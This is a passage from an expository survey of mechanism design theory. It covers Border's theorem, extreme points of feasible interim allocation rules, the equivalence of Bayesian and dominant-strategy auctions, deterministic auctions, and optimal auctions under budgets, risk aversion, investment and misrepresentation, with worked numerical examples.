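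Cai and his co-authors proved that for every feasible interim rule, there is a single ranking of all bidder-types that every priority rule in the lottery can follow, provided that the rules may treat neighboring types as tied. A bidder-type is then at least as likely to win as any lower-ranked type in every combination that contains both. A two-bidder example in the paper shows that this ranking cannot always be the order of the rescaled winning probabilities used to test feasibility.

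Extreme points also shorten the search for a best rule. As in the hyperplane proof, a priority rule maximizes any weighted total of winning probabilities, because the seller can choose the winner separately for each combination of types. *Greedy Allocations and Equitable Matchings* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2022) traces the simplicity of Border's theorem to this step. For a given combination, a greedy method serves the highest weight first, then the next highest, as far as the limits allow. Dunstan and Welsh showed in 1973 that this method is optimal for all weights exactly when the limits are submodular, as the one-item limit is.

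A convex objective also has a maximum at a corner. Its value at a mixture of corners is at most the average of its values at those corners, so at least one of them is at least as good as the mixture. Suppose the objective is the sum of the squares of two bidders' winning probabilities. The fair lottery scores $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, while always giving the item to bidder 1 scores 1. Convex objectives can arise when bidders can invest in raising their valuations before the auction. With a concave objective, as with risk-averse bidders, the best rule may lie in the interior of the feasible set.

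### Scores for continuous types

When types are continuous, the feasible set has infinitely many extreme points. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021), in *Extreme Points and Majorization*, described all of them for auctions with identical bidders where higher types win at least as often as lower ones. If the highest of $n$ bidders' types always gets the item, the type at quantile $s$ wins with probability $s^{n-1}$. At an extreme point, types below some cutoff never win. Each type above the cutoff either wins with probability $s^{n-1}$ or belongs to a range of types that all win with the same probability, the average of $s^{n-1}$ over that range. As with finitely many types, each type either beats the types just below it or has the same winning probability as they do.

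For bidders who differ, earlier work covered only special cases, such as rules that rise in steps or auctions with two bidders. Andreyanov and colleagues described the extreme points for any number of bidders, again among rules that never fall as type rises. An interim rule is feasible if the function $B$ is at most 1 along the principal curve, and they proved that a feasible rule is extreme exactly when $B$ equals 1 along the whole curve. In terms of the sum $\Delta(r)$ of the bidders' $\delta$-transforms, this means that

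$$\Delta(r) = \min(r, T) \quad \text{for all } r \ge 0,$$

where $T$ may be infinite. The probability that the item stays unsold is $e^{-T}$. For example, suppose two bidders compete in an auction that excludes types below the median and otherwise awards the item to the higher type. Each transform rises at rate 1/2 until it reaches $\ln 2$, so $T = 2 \ln 2$, and the item stays unsold a quarter of the time, when both types are below the median.

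A score allocation gives each bidder's type a score that never falls as the type rises. The bidder with the highest positive score wins, and ties for that score have probability zero. Andreyanov and colleagues proved that a feasible rule is extreme if and only if a score allocation produces it. In that case no other ex post rule produces it, and the seller can use $u_i\,y_i(u_i)$, the quantile times the winning probability, as the score.

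To test whether an interim rule is extreme, one can compute these scores from it, award the item to the bidder with the highest score, and check whether the resulting winning probabilities match the original ones. For the rules $y_1(u) = \sqrt{u}$ and $y_2(u) = u^2$, the scores are $u_1^{3/2}$ and $u_2^3$. They always pick the same winner as the scores $u_1$ and $u_2^2$ that produced these rules earlier, so the interim rule is extreme. For the fair lottery between two bidders, the scores are $u_1/2$ and $u_2/2$. The higher type would always win, so a bidder at quantile $u$ would win with probability $u$ instead of 1/2. The lottery is therefore not extreme. It is the average of two extreme rules, always choosing bidder 1 and always choosing bidder 2.

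To show that score allocations are extreme, we can use the scores as weights in a linear objective, giving types with scores of zero or less a negative weight. The seller does best by awarding the item to the bidder with the highest positive weight, and because ties have probability zero, no other feasible interim rule does as well. If this rule were a mixture of two other feasible rules, at least one of them would do as well, which is impossible. Conversely, if $B$ falls below 1 somewhere on the curve, Andreyanov and colleagues construct a small change that can be either added to the rule or subtracted from it without violating Border's condition, so the rule is halfway between two others and therefore not extreme.

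Under a score allocation, a bidder wins when each rival's type is below a cutoff that does not depend on the other rivals' types. An auction can lack this property even if it is deterministic and a higher type always helps a bidder. For example, suppose bidder 1 wins if $u_1$ exceeds the average of $u_2$ and $u_3$, and otherwise the higher of the other two wins. Whether bidder 1 beats a given type of bidder 2 depends on bidder 3's type, so the interim rule is a mixture of other interim rules.

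### The same interim rule in dominant strategies

The interim rule determines whether truthful reporting can be best for a bidder on average, but the ex post rule determines whether it can be best against every combination of the others' reports. Once those reports are fixed, the incentive inequalities are the same as before, with $x_i(t_i, t_{-i})$ in place of $y_i(t_i)$. Payments can therefore make an auction dominant-strategy incentive compatible exactly when $x_i(t_i, t_{-i})$ never falls as $t_i$ rises, for every $t_{-i}$. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that the average of $x_i(t_i, t_{-i})$ over $t_{-i}$ never falls as $t_i$ rises.

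Under the matching rule, every type wins half the time, so without payments no bidder can gain on average by lying. But when bidder 2 reports low, bidder 1 wins by reporting low and loses by reporting high. No payments could then make telling the truth best for both of bidder 1's types, because the high type values the item more but loses. The fair lottery has the same interim rule, and nobody can influence its outcome by lying.

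In *Bayesian and Dominant-Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private-Values Model*, Manelli and Vincent (2010) proved that when types are independent, every Bayesian incentive compatible auction of a single item has a dominant-strategy incentive compatible counterpart with the same interim winning probabilities and the same expected payment for every type.

Their proof uses extreme points. In the original auction, a bidder's interim winning probability never falls as her type rises. The feasible interim rules with this property form a convex set, and its extreme points come from priority rules that never rank a bidder's higher type below her lower one. Under such a priority rule, a higher type never lowers a bidder's chance of winning, whatever types the others have. A lottery over these priority rules delivers the original interim rule. The seller draws the priority rule without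 looking at the reports, so the same is true of the lottery.

Manelli and Vincent worked with continuous types, and *A Constructive Approach to Reduced-Form Auctions with Applications to Multi-Item Mechanism Design* contains a shorter proof for finitely many types. Andreyanov and colleagues obtain the equivalence from their score allocations. The auctions in their lottery are also deterministic and nonbossy. In a nonbossy auction, a bidder cannot change who else gets the item without changing whether she gets it herself.

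In the efficient high-low auction that charged a high winner 8/3 and a low winner 2, a high bidder who knew that her rival was low preferred to report low. We can fix this by charging a high winner 3 if her rival is high and 5/2 if her rival is low, while still charging a low winner 2. A high bidder facing a low rival then gains 1/2 by telling the truth and has an even chance of gaining 1 by lying, which is no better. Facing a high rival, she gains nothing either way. A low bidder would lose money by winning at either of the high winner's prices. Truthful reporting is therefore a dominant strategy. A high bidder still pays 2 on average, so expected revenue is still 5/2.

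Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues (2013) extended the equivalence in *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* to other collective decisions in which each participant's type is a single number and her utility is linear in it. In this setting, the dominant-strategy mechanism preserves every type's expected utility and the expected total surplus.

Their proof uses minimization rather than extreme points. Among all ex post rules with the required averages, they choose the one with the smallest expected sum of squares, which makes the probabilities as even as the averages allow. They then show that this rule rises with each participant's type. For the matching rule, the squares of bidder 1's four winning probabilities add up to 2. The fair lottery has the same averages, and its squares add up to 1, the minimum. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) lists this argument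 among applications of results on measures with given marginals, an area whose results also imply the two-bidder version of Border's theorem.

How far the equivalence extends depends on how types affect preferences. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, fixes a finite set of types and a finite set of prizes that a participant might receive. He asks when the equivalence of Gershkov and colleagues holds in every decision problem built from them, and finds that it does if and only if the utility of type $t$ from prize $x$ has the form

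$$u(t,x) = M(t)\,f(x) + m(t) + g(x).$$

The equivalence requires a single number $M(t)$ to capture every difference in how types trade one prize for another. This condition always holds when there are only two prizes. A bidder in a single-item auction either gets the item or does not, so the equivalence holds however many types she has. The condition can fail with three types and three prizes. In Whitmeyer's simplest case, one type cares only about the first prize, another only about the second, and a third is indifferent among all three. Whenever there are at least three types and three prizes, the utility functions that satisfy the condition form a set of measure zero, so a slight change in preferences usually breaks it.

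### Auctions without coin tosses

Manelli and Vincent's replacement may use a lottery even when the original auction did not, as with the matching rule. Sellers sometimes have to avoid lotteries for transparency or regulatory reasons. With continuous types, they can do so if they need only Bayesian incentive compatibility. Chen, He and colleagues proved in 2019 that for every randomized Bayesian incentive compatible auction with such types, there is a deterministic one with the same interim rule. The matching rule illustrates how this is possible, since each bidder's type acts as a coin flip for the other.

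In December 2025, Liu and colleagues showed that a deterministic auction with dominant strategies cannot always deliver a given interim rule. For example, if a seller with two bidders tosses a coin to choose between the efficient auction and the fair lottery, a bidder at quantile $u$ wins with probability $\tfrac14 + \tfrac{u}{2}$. In a deterministic auction with the same interim probabilities, bidder 1's lowest type would have to beat a particular quarter of bidder 2's types. Dominant strategies would require all of bidder 1's higher types to beat them too, so that quarter of bidder 2's types would never win, although each should win at least a quarter of the time.

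Their deterministic version of Border's theorem covers all such cases for two bidders with continuous types and strictly rising winning probabilities. A deterministic dominant-strategy auction can produce $y_1$ and $y_2$ if and only if

$$y_2\bigl(y_1(u)\bigr) \le u \quad \text{for every quantile } u.$$

In the coin-toss example, $y(y(0)) = y(\tfrac14) = \tfrac38$, which is greater than 0, so the test fails.

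The proof uses a square with bidder 1's quantile on the horizontal axis and bidder 2's on the vertical axis. We color each point according to who wins. In the column above $u_1$, the points that bidder 1 wins have total length $y_1(u_1)$. Bidder 2's points are all at the top of the column, because if she wins with one type, she also wins with any higher type. We can therefore slide bidder 1's points to the bottom without moving bidder 2's. In the same way, we can slide bidder 2's points to the left in each row. Bidder 1 now wins below the curve $u_2 = y_1(u_1)$, and bidder 2 wins to the left of the curve $u_1 = y_2(u_2)$. These two regions are disjoint if and only if the inequality holds. Conversely, if it holds, the two curves define a deterministic auction in which raising a bidder's type never turns a win into a loss.

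If the item is always sold, the regions fill the square and the inequality becomes an equality, so the two functions are inverses. Yang and Yang (2025) had found that the extreme points for two bidders have this property. Therefore, among two-bidder rules that always sell the item, a deterministic dominant-strategy auction can produce only the extreme points.

Liu and colleagues also considered the weaker goal of matching only the sum $y_1(u) + y_2(u)$, which determines revenue and welfare when bidders have the same distribution of valuations. A deterministic dominant-strategy auction cannot always do this. Their counterexample runs a second-price auction with probability 0.75 and otherwise gives the item to bidder 1 for free. The sum is $1.5u + 0.25$, and the item is always sold, so in a deterministic dominant-strategy auction $y_1$ and $y_2$ would be inverses. One bidder's winning probability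 at quantile 0 must then be zero. Say it is bidder 2's, so that $y_1(0) = 0.25$. Applying the inverse property and the sum repeatedly gives $y_1(0.25) = 0.625$, $y_1(0.625) = 0.9375$ and $y_1(0.9375) = 1.03125$, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Matching only two numbers, total revenue and total welfare, is easier than matching the whole sum, but even that can fail with finitely many types. Liu and colleagues give an example with two bidders who value the item at 100, 10 or 1 with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. They checked all 19,683 deterministic ways to award the item and found a Bayesian incentive compatible auction with an expected welfare of 96.2275 and an expected revenue of 85. No other deterministic auction improves on both. In this auction, a bidder with valuation 100 wins against any lower valuation, the winner of each tie is fixed in advance, and the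 seller keeps the item when one bidder values it at 10 and the other at 1. Suppose bidder 1 wins when both valuations are 10 or both are 1. Then against a rival with valuation 1, she wins with a valuation of 1, loses with 10 and wins with 100, so the auction is not dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

By Manelli and Vincent's theorem, a lottery can solve this problem. Here, the seller first offers the item to bidder 2 for 100. If bidder 2 declines, the seller offers it to bidder 1 at a random price: 1 with probability 1/4, 10 with probability 1/2 and 100 with probability 1/4. Both bidders have the same interim winning probabilities as in the earlier auction when bidder 2 wins ties at 100.

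Liu and colleagues proved that no deterministic dominant-strategy auction reaches the same pair of numbers, but they did not calculate how far short such auctions fall. The example is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose that after bidder 2 declines, bidder 1's price depends on bidder 2's reported valuation instead of on chance.

| Auction | Price for bidder 1 if bidder 2 declines | Welfare | Revenue |
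|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized | 1, 10 or 100 at random | 96.2275 | 85 |
| Deterministic, higher welfare | 1 if bidder 2 reported 10, 100 if she reported 1 | 96.2325 | 84.15 |
| Deterministic, higher revenue | 10 if bidder 2 reported 10, 100 if she reported 1 | 96.225 | 85.425 |

The second row shows the highest revenue that a deterministic dominant-strategy auction can raise with welfare of at least 96.2275. If the seller insists on that welfare, giving up coin tosses therefore costs her 0.85 in revenue, or 1%. If she accepts 0.0025 less welfare, she can raise more revenue than before.

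With continuous types, restricting the seller to deterministic dominant-strategy auctions often loses nothing. Liu and colleagues proved that if each bidder's distribution satisfies a standard regularity condition, such auctions can achieve every combination of revenue and welfare that is Pareto-optimal among randomized Bayesian incentive compatible auctions. For identical bidders whose valuations follow a uniform distribution or certain power laws, they can achieve every combination that randomized auctions can, optimal or not. Where a randomized auction would choose at random among bidders whose types fall in the same range, the deterministic one favors bidders in a fixed order. This changes the individual winning probabilities but not their sum.

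A general deterministic version of Border's theorem for three or more bidders is still missing. Liu and colleagues solved the case of three bidders whose chances of winning, $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, do not depend on their own types. They found that a deterministic dominant-strategy auction can produce these chances exactly when

$$c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + 2\sqrt{c_1 c_2 c_3} \;\le\; 1.$$

A lottery can give each of the three bidders a 1/3 chance of winning. Without randomness, the most each can have at the same time is 1/4. An auction achieves this if bidder 1 wins when bidder 2's value is below its median and bidder 3's is above. Likewise, bidder 2 wins when bidder 3's value is below its median and bidder 1's is above, and bidder 3 wins when bidder 1's is below and bidder 2's is above. The item stays unsold when all three values are on the same side of their medians, which happens with probability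 1/4.

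## Finding optimal auctions through interim rules

A seller who wants to maximize revenue can treat the interim winning probabilities $y_i(t_i)$ and the expected payments $q_i(t_i)$ as the unknowns of a linear program. Her objective is expected revenue,

$$\max \; \sum_i \sum_{t_i} f_i(t_i)\, q_i(t_i),$$

and she must satisfy the incentive and participation constraints together with Border's condition for every set of bidder-types. From the solution, she can recover an award rule as a network flow or as a lottery over priority rules.

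Without Border's condition, the program would overstate the revenue an auction can raise. In the high-low example, two bidders each value the item at 3 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose the seller required only that the auction award at most one item on average. In the program's solution, high bidders would always win and low bidders would never win, for an expected revenue of 3, but an actual auction can raise at most 2.5.

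### Myerson's shortcut

Myerson solved the standard problem of auction design in Bayes-Nash equilibrium ten years before Border published his proof, so not all such design depends on this program. The high-low example shows how he could do without the theorem.

Let $x_H$ and $x_L$ be the interim winning probabilities of a high and a low bidder. A low bidder will pay at most $2x_L$. If she pays that much, a high bidder who pretends to be low gains $3x_L - 2x_L = x_L$. The seller must leave a truthful high bidder at least this gain, so a high bidder pays at most $3x_H - x_L$. There are two bidders and each type has probability 1/2, so total expected revenue is

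$$(3x_H - x_L) + 2x_L = 3x_H + x_L.$$

A sale to a high bidder is therefore worth 3 to the seller, and a sale to a low bidder is worth 1. The low bidder's valuation is 2, but each sale to a low type forces the seller to let a high type keep 1 more. These adjusted numbers are called virtual values. The seller can look at each combination of types separately and award the item to the bidder with the highest virtual value. Three of the four combinations contain a high bidder and yield 3, and the fourth yields 1, for an average of 2.5. A high type wins with probability 3/4 and a low type with probability 1/4, and we found these probabilities without using Border's inequalities.

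With continuous types, substituting the envelope formula into expected revenue gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_i \varphi_i(t_i)\, x_i(t)\Bigr], \qquad \varphi_i(t_i) = t_i - \frac{1 - F_i(t_i)}{f_i(t_i)},$$

where $F_i$ is the distribution of bidder $i$'s type and $f_i$ its density, and each bidder's lowest type gains nothing. The best rule awards the item to the bidder with the highest positive virtual value $\varphi_i$. For valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the virtual value is $2t - 1$, so the optimal auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2. Roughgarden notes that this holds for any number of bidders. If virtual values rise with type, a higher type never wins less often, and the incentive constraints take care of themselves.

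The shortcut works because revenue is a weighted sum of winning probabilities, with weights known in advance, and because the best rule for each combination of types also satisfies all the other constraints. It stops working if revenue is nonlinear in the interim probabilities, since the value of awarding the item in one combination then depends on what happens in the others. It can also fail if the seller faces an additional constraint on interim quantities. Che and colleagues give limits on payments and outside options that depend on bidders' types as examples. The seller can use the envelope formula to check such a constraint for an interim rule, but she can't check it by looking at a single combination of types.

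### A cap on payments

Suppose neither bidder in the high-low example can pay more than 1.5, and bidders pay whether they win or lose. The efficient auction that raises 2.5 is no longer possible, because it charges a high bidder $3 \cdot \tfrac34 - \tfrac14 = 2$ on average.

To find the new optimum, we can put an upper bound on revenue and then look for an auction that reaches it. A high bidder's payment is at most 1.5 because of the cap and at most $3x_H - x_L$ because of her incentives. It is therefore at most the average of the two, $0.75 + 1.5x_H - 0.5x_L$. Adding the low bidder's payment of at most $2x_L$ gives

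$$\text{revenue} \;\le\; 0.75 + 1.5\,(x_H + x_L) \;\le\; 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25.$$

The last step uses Border's condition for the set of all types, $x_H + x_L \le 1$. To reach the bound, the item must always be sold and both limits on the high bidder's payment must bind. Then $x_H + x_L = 1$ and $3x_H - x_L = 1.5$, so $x_H = 0.625$ and $x_L = 0.375$. A high bidder pays 1.5 and a low bidder pays 0.75.

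| Constraint | Value | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| High bidder's gain from telling the truth | 1.875 − 1.5 = 0.375 | at least 1.125 − 0.75 = 0.375, her gain from lying |
| Low bidder's gain from telling the truth | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 | at least 1.25 − 1.5 = −0.25, her gain from lying |
| Participation, high and low | 0.375 and 0 | at least 0 |
| Payment, high and low | 1.5 and 0.75 | at most 1.5 |
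| Border's condition, high types | 0.625 | at most 0.75 |
| Border's condition, low types | 0.375 | at most 0.75 |
| Border's condition, all types | 1 | at most 1 |

The seller can achieve the winning probabilities 0.625 and 0.375 by flipping a fair coin to choose between the efficient auction and a fair lottery. These probabilities lie halfway between the efficient auction's 3/4 and 1/4 and the lottery's 1/2 and 1/2. Under this award rule, a high bidder who meets a low one wins with probability 3/4.

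Virtual values alone would not have led us to this rule. Suppose the seller accounts for the cap by subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ for every unit that high bidders pay. Her objective becomes

$$3x_H + x_L - \lambda(3x_H - x_L) = (3 - 3\lambda)\,x_H + (1 + \lambda)\,x_L.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1/2, high types have the higher weight and always beat low types, so their payment exceeds the cap. If $\lambda$ is above 1/2, low types have the higher weight, but no payments can make an auction that favors them incentive compatible. If $\lambda$ is 1/2, both weights are 1.5, and every rule that always sells the item gets the same score. Comparing weights within a combination therefore doesn't determine how often a high bidder should beat a low one. The interim program determines this from the cap and Border's condition together.

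The result also depends on charging losers. If only the winner paid, revenue could never exceed 1.5, the most that one bidder can pay.

### Bidders with limited budgets

Bidders often face caps on what they can pay. A firm may value a spectrum license at more than it can borrow, and the seller may know neither its valuation nor its budget. *Optimal Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* (Pai and Vohra, 2011) studies the sale of one item to buyers whose types consist of a valuation and a budget.

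Pai and Vohra show why a seller loses revenue by treating a buyer with valuation $v$ and budget $b$ as if her valuation were the smaller of the two and then applying Myerson's method. Suppose two buyers have a known budget of 1 and valuations spread evenly between 0 and 2. After the adjustment, half of all types have a valuation of exactly 1, and Myerson's auction sells only to these types. If buyers pay whether they win or lose, each of these types pays 0.75, and expected revenue is 0.75. No buyer spends her whole budget, although some would pay more for a better chance of winning.

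Type-by-type maximization fails because the payment of a buyer with a high valuation depends on how often buyers with lower valuations win. With whole-number valuations, a buyer with valuation $v$ and winning probability $a(v)$ pays at most

$$p(v) = v\,a(v) - \sum_{v' < v} a(v'),$$

so a budget limits a whole list of interim probabilities at once. Border's condition turns the seller's problem into a linear program in these probabilities. Pai and Vohra solve the program by finding a matching solution to its dual, which assigns a price to every constraint. The same approach also works for private budgets.

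When all buyers have the same known budget, the price $\eta$ of the budget constraint changes a buyer's virtual value to

$$\varphi(v) + \frac{\eta}{f(v)}.$$

The added term makes sales to lower types more attractive, because those sales reduce what higher types have to pay. If the density of valuations never rises and virtual values increase, the optimal auction has two cutoffs. Buyers below the lower cutoff never win. Buyers above the upper cutoff all pay their full budget and have the same chance of winning. Between the cutoffs, the buyer with the higher valuation wins. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jacques Robert described this auction in 1996. Pai and Vohra found that if the density rises somewhere, the seller may also have to pool types in the middle, which the earlier work had overlooked.

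For the two buyers with a budget of 1, their formulas give cutoffs of about 0.95 and 1.55 and an expected revenue of about 0.82, 10% more than the adjusted Myerson auction raises. Without budgets, the lower cutoff would be 1.

Private budgets make a further distortion optimal. Suppose budgets are either low or high, with equal probability. Low-budget buyers above some valuation all spend their entire budget, and the optimal auction pools them with high-budget buyers whose valuations are only slightly above that cutoff. The seller can run it as an all-pay auction, in which all buyers pay their bids, but she treats any bid slightly above the low budget as equal to it and breaks the tie at random. To be sure of beating the low-budget buyers, a high-budget buyer must therefore bid substantially more, and those with valuations only slightly above the cutoff prefer the random tie-break.

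The interim program limits only a buyer's expected payment, whereas a budget limits what she actually pays. All-pay auctions are useful here because each buyer's payment depends only on her own report, so her expected and actual payments are equal.

The solution also bears on the debate over subsidizing bidders. Ian Ayres and Peter Cramton argued that subsidies for women and minority bidders had raised revenue in American spectrum auctions by making other bidders compete harder. Pai and Vohra found that in the optimal auction, lump-sum subsidies to buyers with low budgets don't raise revenue, even if the seller knows the budgets. The seller does better to help these buyers by changing the winning rule. On this view, arguments for subsidies depend on the seller using an auction that was not optimal to begin with. The journal version, *Optimal auctions with financially constrained buyers* (Pai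 and Vohra, 2014), also concludes that subsidies cannot increase revenue.

Budgets can also lead the seller to exclude fewer buyers, as Che and colleagues found in a model of selling licenses to firms. If each bidder in the high-low example is high with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, the virtual value of a low type is $2 - 3 = -1$, so without a cap the seller never sells to low bidders. A high bidder wins with probability 0.625 and pays 1.875. Excluding low bidders only serves to make high bidders pay more, so complete exclusion no longer helps if no bidder can pay more than 1.8. The seller can let low bidders win with probability 0.075 and still charge high bidders 1.8. She then earns 2.775, compared with 2.7 if she still excludes low bidders and just lowers the price for high bidders to 1.8.

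### Risk-averse bidders

When buyers are risk-averse, revenue and the incentive constraints are both nonlinear in the winning probabilities. Myerson's method therefore doesn't apply, so Maskin and Riley needed a test of which winning probabilities are feasible. In their optimal auction, losing bidders pay a penalty if they bid low and receive compensation if they bid high.

Risk aversion helps the seller because it lets her make imitating a lower type unattractive to a bidder. This is easiest to see under constant risk aversion, where a bidder's attitude to a gamble doesn't change when all its prizes grow by the same amount or in the same proportion. Let $g(x)$ be the sure amount a bidder values as much as a probability $x$ of winning one dollar. For a risk-neutral bidder $g(x) = x$, and for a risk-averse bidder it is lower, say $g(x) = x^2$. The seller can fully insure truthful bidders,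 so that they gain the same amount whether they win or lose. A higher type who imitates a lower one would still face a gamble, because winning is worth more to the higher type. If the lower type wins with probability $x$, the seller has to leave the higher type only $g(x)$ times the difference in valuations, which is what this gamble is worth to her.

Suppose two bidders value the item at 4 or 1 with equal probability. If they are risk-neutral, the virtual value of a low type is $1 - 3 = -2$. The seller excludes low types and earns $4 \cdot \tfrac34 = 3$. If $g(x) = x^2$, her revenue is

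$$4x_H + x_L - 3x_L^2.$$

Giving low types a first small chance of winning now requires almost no concessions to high types. Revenue is highest, at about 3.083, when $x_H = \tfrac34$ and $x_L = \tfrac16$. The seller can achieve this by always preferring a high bidder and selling the item two-thirds of the time when both bidders are low. Always selling when both are low would raise 3.0625, and never selling then would raise 3. A rule that chooses the best outcome separately for each combination of types would either always sell or never sell to two low bidders, unless the seller already knew the optimal $x_L$.

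Earlier work had solved this model for identical bidders. Andreyanov and colleagues allow them to differ, and their one-curve test of feasibility makes the problem manageable. They found that whenever revenue is concave in the winning probabilities, as it is with risk-averse bidders, the seller reduces the winning probabilities of unprofitable types step by step. She excludes a type completely only if even a small chance of winning would lose money. (Their result assumes regularity conditions that extend Myerson's requirement that virtual values rise with type.)

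In one of their examples, two risk-neutral bidders compete with a risk-averse one for whom $g(x) = x^2$. Each bidder's valuation is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The formulas give these winning probabilities.

| Valuation | Risk-neutral bidder | Risk-averse bidder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The auction favors the risk-averse bidder below a valuation of about 0.71 and the risk-neutral bidders above it. At low valuations, selling to the risk-averse bidder costs the seller little because her higher types dislike the gamble of imitating a low type. That advantage shrinks as her winning probability approaches 1, since a nearly certain prize involves little risk.

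### Bidders who invest before the auction

Some bidders can raise their valuations before the auction, for example by preparing to use what they hope to buy. A bidder invests more if she is more likely to win, so her valuation depends on her interim winning probability. Andreyanov and colleagues consider a bidder of type $\theta$ who can spend $a^2$ to get a valuation of $2\sqrt{\theta}\,a$. If she expects to win with probability $x$, her best choice is $a = \sqrt{\theta}\,x$, which leaves her with $\theta x^2$ before she pays the seller. The seller's revenue from this type is $\varphi(\theta)\,x^2$, where $\varphi$ is again the virtual value.

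The square makes it costly to spread winning chances over many bidders, because everyone with some chance of winning invests but only the winner's investment is useful. Myerson's auction ignores this cost. It also favors weak bidders to make strong ones pay more, which duplicates even more investment.

The paper's main example has one strong bidder and two weak ones. At quantile $u$, the strong bidder's virtual value is $u^{8/7}$ and each weak bidder's is $u^2$.

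| Auction | Strong bidder's overall chance | Each weak bidder's overall chance | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.461 |
| Sell only to the strong bidder | 1 | 0 | 0.467 |
| Optimal | 0.78 | 0.11 | 0.474 |

Myerson's auction raises less revenue than one that excludes the weak bidders. Excluding them is still not optimal, because a weak bidder with a very high type can add more revenue than a strong bidder with a low type.

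To maximize revenue, the seller would like to give the item to the bidder with the highest marginal revenue, the extra revenue from a small increase in that bidder's winning probability. Marginal revenue here is $2\varphi x$. Since $x$ depends on who wins, the seller can't rank the bidders before knowing the solution.

The $\delta$-transforms used to test feasibility break this circle. At point $r$ on the principal curve, bidder $i$ has quantile $e^{-\delta_i}$ and winning probability $e^{\delta_i - r}$. Marginal revenue at that point is therefore

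$$2e^{-\delta_1/7 - r} \text{ for the strong bidder}, \qquad 2e^{-\delta_i - r} \text{ for a weak one}.$$

Setting them equal gives $\delta_1 = 7\delta_2 = 7\delta_3$. If the item is always sold at an extreme point of the feasible set, the three transforms must also sum to $r$, so $\delta_1 = \tfrac79 r$ and $\delta_2 = \delta_3 = \tfrac19 r$. These are the transforms of the power rules $y_1(u) = u^{2/7}$ and $y_2(u) = y_3(u) = u^8$. The seller can deliver these rules by giving the strong bidder a score of $u^{1/7}$ and each weak bidder a score of $u$, then awarding the item to the bidder with the highest score.

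Andreyanov and colleagues proved that equalizing marginal revenue along the curve gives the unique optimum if their regularity conditions hold and the common marginal revenue never becomes negative. The proof treats position on the curve as time and the growth of each $\delta_i$ as something the seller controls, with Border's condition limiting the total at every moment. They also show that, for a family of investment problems that includes this one, the optimal auction favors the strongest bidder and disadvantages the weakest compared with Myerson's auction, as long as certain standard measures of strength identify the same bidders as strongest and weakest.

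When the seller values the item herself, she may want to exclude some types. In the investment model she gives them no chance of winning, because a small chance induces little investment. The cutoffs also interact. Suppose the seller values the item at 1/4 and faces one ordinary bidder and one whose valuation comes entirely from investment. Both have a virtual value of $u^2$ at quantile $u$. The ordinary bidder's cutoff is at quantile 0.5, as in Myerson's auction, but the investing bidder's cutoff is about 0.63. The seller excludes some investing types who would have been profitable, because this lets the ordinary bidder win more often.

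### Buying when cheaper may mean worse

In procurement, where a buyer chooses among sellers, the seller with the lowest price may have the worst product. Zhang studies a buyer who can't observe or verify quality at the time of purchase, such as a government ordering a transport system whose reliability becomes clear only years later. Each seller privately knows her quality, which is also her cost.

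Suppose two sellers each have a cost of 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the buyer values a low-cost seller's product at 2 and a high-cost seller's at 5. To keep low-cost sellers from exaggerating their costs, the buyer must leave them a profit of 1 for every purchase from a high-cost seller. A purchase is therefore worth $2 - 1 = 1$ to her if the seller's cost is low and $5 - 2 - 1 = 2$ if it is high. She would prefer to buy from high-cost sellers, but low-cost sellers would then pretend to have high costs, so incentive compatibility requires low-cost sellers to win at least as often as high-cost ones. Under this restriction and Border's condition, the best interim winning probability is 1/2 for both types. The buyer offers a price of 2 and picks a seller by lottery, which gains her 1.5 on average. Price competition, in which a low-cost seller wins whenever there is one, would gain her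 only 1.25.

With continuous types, quality concerns may be serious at some cost levels and mild at others. Zhang used the majorization form of Border's condition to find where the buyer should pool sellers and where she should let them compete. The optimal mechanism is an auction that permits bids only within certain intervals, and the lowest bid wins. A seller who would like to bid in a gap moves up to the next permitted bid, so everyone in the gap ties and a lottery decides between them. The winner usually receives the second-lowest bid, but sometimes receives less so that sellers don't gain by dropping to a lower interval to break a tie.

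The theorem is convenient but not necessary in the simplest version of this problem, because Myerson had already handled falling virtual values in 1981 by averaging them over a range of types. It helps more when the buyer also cares about total surplus but must not lose money on average. This requirement links all combinations of types, and the optimal auction may need a random reserve price.

### Applicants who exaggerate

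A housing authority or research funder usually can't charge applicants for what it gives away, so it relies on evidence of need or merit, which applicants can exaggerate with effort. In *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, Li and Qiu (2026) model a planner who wants to give items to the most deserving applicants but also cares about applicants' welfare, which falls when they waste effort on exaggeration.

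Suppose two applicants compete for one grant, which is worth 1 to each of them. Each has a merit of 3 or 2 with equal probability, and exaggerating by one unit costs 0.25. If the better applicant always wins, a high applicant wins with probability 3/4 and a low one with probability 1/4. A low applicant could then gain 1/2, before the cost of exaggerating, by passing for a high one. To prevent this, high applicants must exaggerate by a full unit, which costs them 0.25 and gives the planner no more information than honest reports would.

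The planner can instead choose winning probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, the same as in the auction with capped payments. The gap between them, 0.25, now equals the effort a low applicant would need to pass for a high one, so nobody exaggerates. The winner's average merit falls from 2.75 to 2.625, but the two applicants' combined expected effort falls by 0.25. The flatter rule is better unless the planner gives merit more than twice the weight of the applicants' welfare. A rule halfway between the two rules has half the loss in merit and half the saving in effort, so it is never better than both.

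The planner can't solve this problem one combination at a time, because an applicant's temptation to exaggerate depends on how interim winning probabilities differ between types. Li and Qiu use Border's condition to identify which probabilities are possible, and choose these probabilities together with each type's expected utility. The choices that satisfy the incentive constraints don't form a convex set, so Li and Qiu can't search for the optimum among extreme points. They prove that the best mechanism treats identical applicants alike, then use optimal control to find it.

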